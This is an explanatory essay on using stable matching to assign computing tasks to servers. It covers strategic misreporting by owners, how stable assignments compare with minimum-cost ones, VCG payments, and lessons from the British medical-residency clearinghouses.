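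With a sticky rule, today's assignment affects tomorrow's. Suppose servers A and B have one slot each, and t1 is the only task today. Tomorrow t2 will arrive and apply to A, which scores t2 at 52 and t1 at 50. A gives a bonus of 5 to a task it already holds. These are the values to t1's owner:

| t1's list today | Value today | Value tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful: B, A | 10 on B | 2 on B | 12 |
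| False: A, B | 9 on A | 10 on A | 19 |

The false list gets t1 onto A early, and the bonus then keeps t2 out. With a bonus of less than 2, t2 would take A anyway and the lie would leave the owner one unit worse off. An operator who worries about this can use smaller bonuses or recompute from scratch, but will have to move tasks more often.

Repetition also makes profitable lies easier to find. If the matching runs only once a year, a server owner who does not know the tasks' lists takes a risk by dropping a task from its own list. If the operator reruns the matching every 10 seconds, or 8,640 times a day, the owner can try a false list in one run and keep it if it works. Evidence that few hospitals could gain by misreporting in a yearly match is therefore less reassuring for a fast scheduler.

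There is less theory for repeated matching than for a single run. *Dynamically Stable Matching* (2019) defines stability for markets that match over several periods and notes that participants may misreport even under procedures that are strategy-proof in a single period. It leaves open whether an algorithm can produce such matchings with three or more periods.

Akamai writes the rankings for both sides, so these lies matter less there, but outsiders still try to influence the assignment. Network operators often steer traffic by changing the routes they advertise, for example by making a path look longer than it is. According to Yeung's talk, this does not work on Akamai's assignment, which ignores advertised path length and uses measured delay, throughput and packet loss. Yeung advises operators who think they are getting too much or too little traffic on a link to contact Akamai instead.

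## Weighing a stable assignment against the cheapest one

When one operator owns every task and server, a blocking pair does no harm by itself, so the operator might do better to ignore stability and choose the assignment with the lowest total delay, energy use or cost. That total can be far lower than in any stable assignment.

### An example: 50 milliseconds against 23

Two servers have one slot each, and two tasks have these delays:

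| | Server A | Server B |
|---|---|---|
| Task t1 | 10 ms | 12 ms |
| Task t2 | 11 ms | 40 ms |

The tasks and the servers all rank by delay, shortest first. Task t1 and server A are each other's first choice, so every stable assignment pairs them and puts t2 on B, for a total delay of 50 milliseconds. Putting t1 on B and t2 on A would total only 23 milliseconds.

The assignment with the lower total running time has one blocking pair, t1 and A. Task t1 would finish 2 milliseconds sooner on A, and A would run a task that takes 1 millisecond less than t2. But t2 would have to move to B, where it takes 29 milliseconds longer. The definition of a blocking pair doesn't include the size of the gains or the loss to the displaced task.

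Deferred acceptance uses only rankings, so it cannot take these amounts into account. If t2 took 12.5 milliseconds on B instead of 40, every ranking would stay the same, but the stable assignment would have the lower total time, 22.5 milliseconds. No procedure that uses only rankings can find the assignment with the lowest total time in both cases.

### Reasons to want stability anyway

Xu and Li considered optimisation for Anchor, their system for placing virtual machines, and gave several reasons for choosing stable matching instead.

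One reason for choosing stable matching over optimisation was speed, which also matters to companies that redo the assignment as often as Akamai. Xu and Li argued that optimisation solvers scale badly, noting that VMware's scheduler could manage at most 32 servers and 1,280 virtual machines per cluster. But that was the limit of one product, and some exact methods are also fast when all tasks take equal slots.

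They also wanted to enforce policies. A server's ranking may reflect a contract that gives some customers priority, and an optimiser that minimises the sum of everyone's ranks might put a low-priority machine on a server reserved for those customers. If the operator had promised A to t1's owner, the 23-millisecond assignment would break that promise. In the example, though, A prefers t1 only because t1 runs 1 millisecond faster there. An operator can also add such a promise to an optimiser as a constraint.

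A third advantage is that preference lists can express many goals. Anchor sorts each list by several factors in order of importance. In one test, servers ranked virtual machines first by how much memory their operating systems could share, and then by size. This doubled the memory saved compared with ranking by size alone, an increase of about 400 megabytes per server. Xu and Li had to change only the rankings, not the matching software.

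Their last reason was that cloud customers and operators have separate interests. This may apply to an operator who owns the servers and takes tasks from outside customers, but it does not apply to one who owns everything. Boston's schools are in a similar position, because they cannot make private deals with families. Roth explains that the city adopted deferred acceptance mainly because it let families safely report their true preferences.

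An operator can sometimes get a stable assignment with low total delay by changing the servers' rankings. Suppose each server ranks tasks by how much longer they would take on the other server. A then ranks t2 first, since t2 would take 29 milliseconds longer on B and t1 only 2. Deferred acceptance puts t2 on A and t1 on B, which is stable under the new rankings and totals 23 milliseconds. With two servers and enough slots for every task, this rule always gives the lowest total delay. With more servers it is only a rule of thumb, because how much longer a task would take elsewhere depends on which other servers have room.

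### Finding the cheapest assignment

The usual alternative to stable matching is minimum-cost assignment. It needs a cost c(t, s) for each acceptable pair of task t and server s, and each server's capacity q(s). Let x(t, s) be 1 if t runs on s and 0 otherwise. The problem is to minimise

Σ c(t, s) × x(t, s)

while giving each task exactly one server and each server s at most q(s) tasks.

If x can take any value between 0 and 1, this becomes a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. A fractional x would mean splitting a task, but when every task takes one slot, there is always an optimal solution in which every x is 0 or 1. Ordinary linear-programming software can therefore solve the original problem exactly.

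Another exact method adds the tasks one at a time, each time using the chain of moves that adds least to the total cost. In the example, t1 first takes A, at a cost of 10. Task t2 could then take B, which adds 40, or take A for 11 and push t1 to B, which adds 2 more. The second option adds only 13, so the method uses it, for a total of 23. The chain resembles a rejection chain, except that t1 moves because this gives a lower total, regardless of what A prefers. With n tasks and L acceptable pairs, the work can grow roughly as n × L, compared with L for deferred acceptance.

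Unequal task sizes make finding an exact solution NP-hard, as they do for stable matching. *SeLR* (2025), a study of sending tasks to nearby servers, describes two approximate methods. One solves the problem with fractions allowed, then gives tasks the options with the highest fractional values that still fit. The other takes the tasks one at a time and gives each the best option that fits. Its results depend heavily on the order of the tasks, so *SeLR* tries 100 random orders.

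Minimum-cost assignment also needs costs that are comparable between tasks. If a millisecond of delay mattered 20 times as much to t1's owner as to t2's, the stable assignment would total 240 units and the other one 251. Measurement errors that leave every ranking unchanged don't affect the result of deferred acceptance, but they might change which assignment has the lowest total cost.

### Using payments to get truthful costs

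Without payments, owners have a reason to exaggerate how long their tasks take. If t1's owner claims that t1 takes 45 milliseconds on B, the 23-millisecond assignment appears to take 56 milliseconds. The operator then chooses the other assignment, so t1 gets A.

The operator can prevent this by charging each owner for the cost their tasks impose on others. Economists call this the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism. Suppose each millisecond of delay costs a task's owner one cent. If both owners are truthful, t2 gets A and delays t1 by 2 milliseconds, so t2's owner pays 2 cents. The owner of t1 pays nothing, because t2 would be on A with or without t1. If t1's owner lies to get A, they pay 29 cents for a gain worth 2 cents.

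Truthful reporting is then best for each owner whatever the others report. This also holds for owners with several tasks if the operator calculates the charge per owner instead of per task. Under deferred acceptance, such owners can sometimes gain by lying.

The charges work like prices. Server A costs 2 cents and B is free. At these prices t2 prefers A, and t1 does equally well on either server. As Roth explains, the prices come from the dual of the linear program, a companion problem whose solution gives a value for each limited resource. The economists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik studied assignments with money in 1972.

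With these prices, the cheapest assignment is also stable if servers care only about what they are paid. To win A, t1's owner would have to pay more than 2 cents to save 2 milliseconds. The conflict between the stable total of 50 and the cheapest total of 23 therefore disappears if the participants can pay each other and value everything in money.

Money can also make deferred acceptance easier to manipulate. In an earlier example, a false list for one task helped two others and left the first no worse off. Roth points out that if payments are possible, either of those two can give the first a penny, so that all three gain.

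The charges keep owners honest only if the operator finds the cheapest assignment, and an approximate solution can bring back the incentive to lie. The operator may also lose money if servers have private costs. Suppose a task is worth $10 to its owner and running it costs a server's owner $4. To keep both honest, the operator charges the task's owner $4 and pays the server's owner $10, and so loses $6.

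### How much stability can cost

*The Price of Matching Selfish Vertices* (Emek, Langner and Wattenhofer, 2011) compares stable and cheapest matchings when both members of a pair want to keep its cost low. In general, the ratio between the two total costs has no upper limit. If t2's delay on B rises from 40 milliseconds to a million, the stable total rises with it, while the cheapest total stays at 23 milliseconds.

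The ratio of the stable total to the cheapest total is limited if the costs behave like distances, so that no direct route is longer than a detour. The detour from t2 to B through A and t1 has length 11 + 10 + 12 = 33, so t2's cost on B could be at most 33. The stable total would then be at most 43, less than twice the cheapest total of 23. With n tasks and n one-slot servers, the worst possible ratio grows as n^0.58. It is 2 for two tasks, 3.5 for four and about 114 for 1,024. Real delays also depend on processor speed and queues, so they may not obey the distance rule.

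Emek and colleagues also studied a weaker form of stability, in which two participants leave their partners only if both would cut their delays by more than a factor of α. In the 23-millisecond assignment, A's delay would fall from 11 to 10, a factor of 1.1, so the assignment counts as stable if α is at least 1.1. With α = 2, the worst-case ratio for the best such matching grows only as n^0.32.

Stable matching looks better when the goal is to maximize value than when it is to minimize cost. *Friendship, Altruism, and Reward Sharing in Stable Matching and Contribution Games* (2012) shows that if both members of a pair receive the same value and participants care only about themselves, some stable matching has at least half the maximum total value. This is because each pair found only in the best matching shares a member with a stable pair worth at least as much, and each stable pair can share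 members with at most two such pairs.

But this guarantee may not help an operator who cares about delay. If a task's value is 50 minus its delay in milliseconds, the stable assignment in the example has a total value of 50, while the assignment with the least total delay has a value of 77. The stable assignment achieves 65% of the maximum value, but its total delay is more than twice the minimum.

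An operator can find the cheapest of several stable assignments in polynomial time. *Computational Complexity of Stable Marriage and Stable Roommates and Their Variants* (2019) describes two substitutes for cost that need only rankings: the sum of the ranks participants give their matches, and the worst of those ranks.

The sum of ranks can favour the side with longer lists. If a first choice counts as 0, the three stable matchings in the earlier example with four tasks and two servers have sums of 10 for the task-optimal one, 8 for the one in between and 6 for the server-optimal one. Each task lists only two servers, so it adds at most 1 to the sum, while a server can add up to 3 for each task it holds.

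### Comparisons from edge and cloud computing

Published tests rarely measure what stability costs:

| System | Reported result | Optimal solver among the baselines? |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 15% less migration time than the optimum, but the optimum needs 15% less network traffic | Yes |
| BARGAIN-MATCH (2022) | Higher total utility than the other methods | No |
| Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) | At least 7.6% less delay, and at least a 6.6% better task completion ratio | No |
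| Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) | 2.5% less delay than the best benchmark, and 3.1% less energy than the best learning algorithm | No |

The last three systems beat their baselines on the quantities they were designed to optimise. No method can beat an exact solution to the same problem, so the results show only that these systems beat inexact methods. The gains also may not come from matching. Wang, Sun and colleagues, for example, combine it with a learning algorithm that also controls a drone's route.

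Xu and Li did compare Anchor with an optimal solver, but their comparison has a different problem. In a small experiment, they moved two virtual machines, with 512 and 768 megabytes of memory, to two servers. Server 1 was one network hop away and had a 500-megabit connection, while server 2 was two hops away and had an 800-megabit connection. They report that Anchor put the smaller machine on server 1 and the larger one on server 2, while the optimiser did the reverse. The larger machine took 21 seconds to move under Anchor and 26 under the optimiser, but the optimiser's assignment caused less traffic, at 2,342 megabytes compared with 2,629.

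Under the rankings described, however, Anchor's assignment is unstable. Both machines prefer server 2 because its connection is faster, and both servers prefer the machine with less memory. That machine and server 2 therefore form a blocking pair, and the optimiser's assignment is the only stable one.

The 15% figures are averages over 100 runs of simulations with 150 to 450 virtual machines. The optimiser minimised a combined score (machine size × hops / bandwidth), but the comparison measured migration time and traffic separately. Anchor could therefore beat the optimiser's assignment on time, and the results do not show how much worse it did on the combined score.

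None of these results measures what owners could gain by misreporting. Sun, Chen and colleagues designed their contracts to discourage false reports, but their headline figures cover only delay, completed tasks, throughput and fairness.

An operator whose tasks all take one slot can measure how much more a stable assignment costs than the cheapest one by computing both from a day's records and comparing their totals.

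### Clearinghouses that lasted and clearinghouses that failed

Stability matters more when participants can leave. The best evidence comes from the British schemes for placing new doctors. Roth (1991), in *A Natural Experiment in the Organization of Entry Level Labor Markets*, studied seven of them, and Roth (2002), in *The Economist as Engineer*, added Sheffield's:

| Schemes | Method | Stable? | In use in 2002? |
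|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh (from 1969), Cardiff | Deferred acceptance | Yes | Yes |
| Newcastle, Birmingham, Sheffield, Edinburgh (1967) | Priority matching | No | No |
| London Hospital, Cambridge | Linear programming | No | Yes |

The matching programs in Newcastle and Birmingham multiplied the student's ranking of a senior doctor by the doctor's ranking of the student, and matched the pairs with the lowest products first. In Roth's example, a doctor and a student rank each other third, which gives a product of 9. The program makes other matches first, and both end up with their sixth choice. If either had ranked the other first, the program would have matched them.

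A doctor and a student could therefore secure a match by agreeing in advance to rank each other first. As more pairs did this, people who followed the rules found fewer good partners left. Shortly before Newcastle abandoned its scheme in 1981, participants were listing only a first preference in up to 80% of cases.

The two linear-programming schemes are the closest to minimum-cost assignment. The London Hospital gave 20, 14, 9 and 5 points for first to fourth choices and maximised the total. In another of Roth's examples, the highest-scoring assignment totals 108 but separates a doctor and a student who rank each other first. The only stable matching scores 98.

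Both schemes survived even though they could produce unstable matchings. They served the two smallest markets, each for graduates of a single medical school, and an organiser told Roth that refusing a post was "pretty bad form". Private deals were also less reliable, because ranking each other first did not guarantee a match. In later experiments by Ünver, linear programming did no better than priority matching in otherwise identical markets, so the schemes probably survived because of their setting.

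Kagel and Roth tested deferred acceptance and priority matching in a laboratory with six "firms" and six "workers" per market. A successful match paid $4 to $16, but matching early cost each partner $1 or $2. The first ten markets had no clearinghouse, and each of the next 15 had one that used one of the two methods in the final period. By the last five markets, early matching had become less common with deferred acceptance but not with priority matching.

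Other professions have also mostly kept stable procedures and abandoned unstable ones. American osteopaths abandoned an unstable procedure, and the stable one they adopted in 1994 was still in use in 2002. But lawyers in British Columbia stopped using a stable procedure in 1996, so stability does not guarantee that a procedure will last.

### Whether independent server owners would leave

Roth concluded that blocking pairs matter mainly when participants can find them and act on them. The Edinburgh and Cardiff schemes sometimes produced blocking pairs because of scheduling problems and other complications, but nobody could predict these pairs or plan around them.

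Server owners could find blocking pairs more easily than doctors could, because software can query hundreds of servers in a second, while a doctor has to telephone hospitals. Owners who don't know each other also feel little of the social pressure that may have kept the London and Cambridge schemes going. But if customers can reach the servers only through the operator's platform, owners and customers may have no way to make a private deal.

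The length of an assignment matters too. A new doctor holds a post for months, so a better one is worth some effort. Nobody would negotiate a private contract to save 2 milliseconds on one task, but a customer and a server that form a blocking pair in every run could gain a lot over a year. An operator should therefore focus mainly on blocking pairs that recur.

Prices are the biggest difference between the American medical match and server markets. Hospitals in the match set salaries in advance and do not negotiate them with individual doctors. Server owners can often change their prices, and t2's owner could then pay A's owner enough to turn t1 away. Experience with the medical match is therefore a better guide to server markets with fixed prices and long assignments than to markets where owners bargain over each task.
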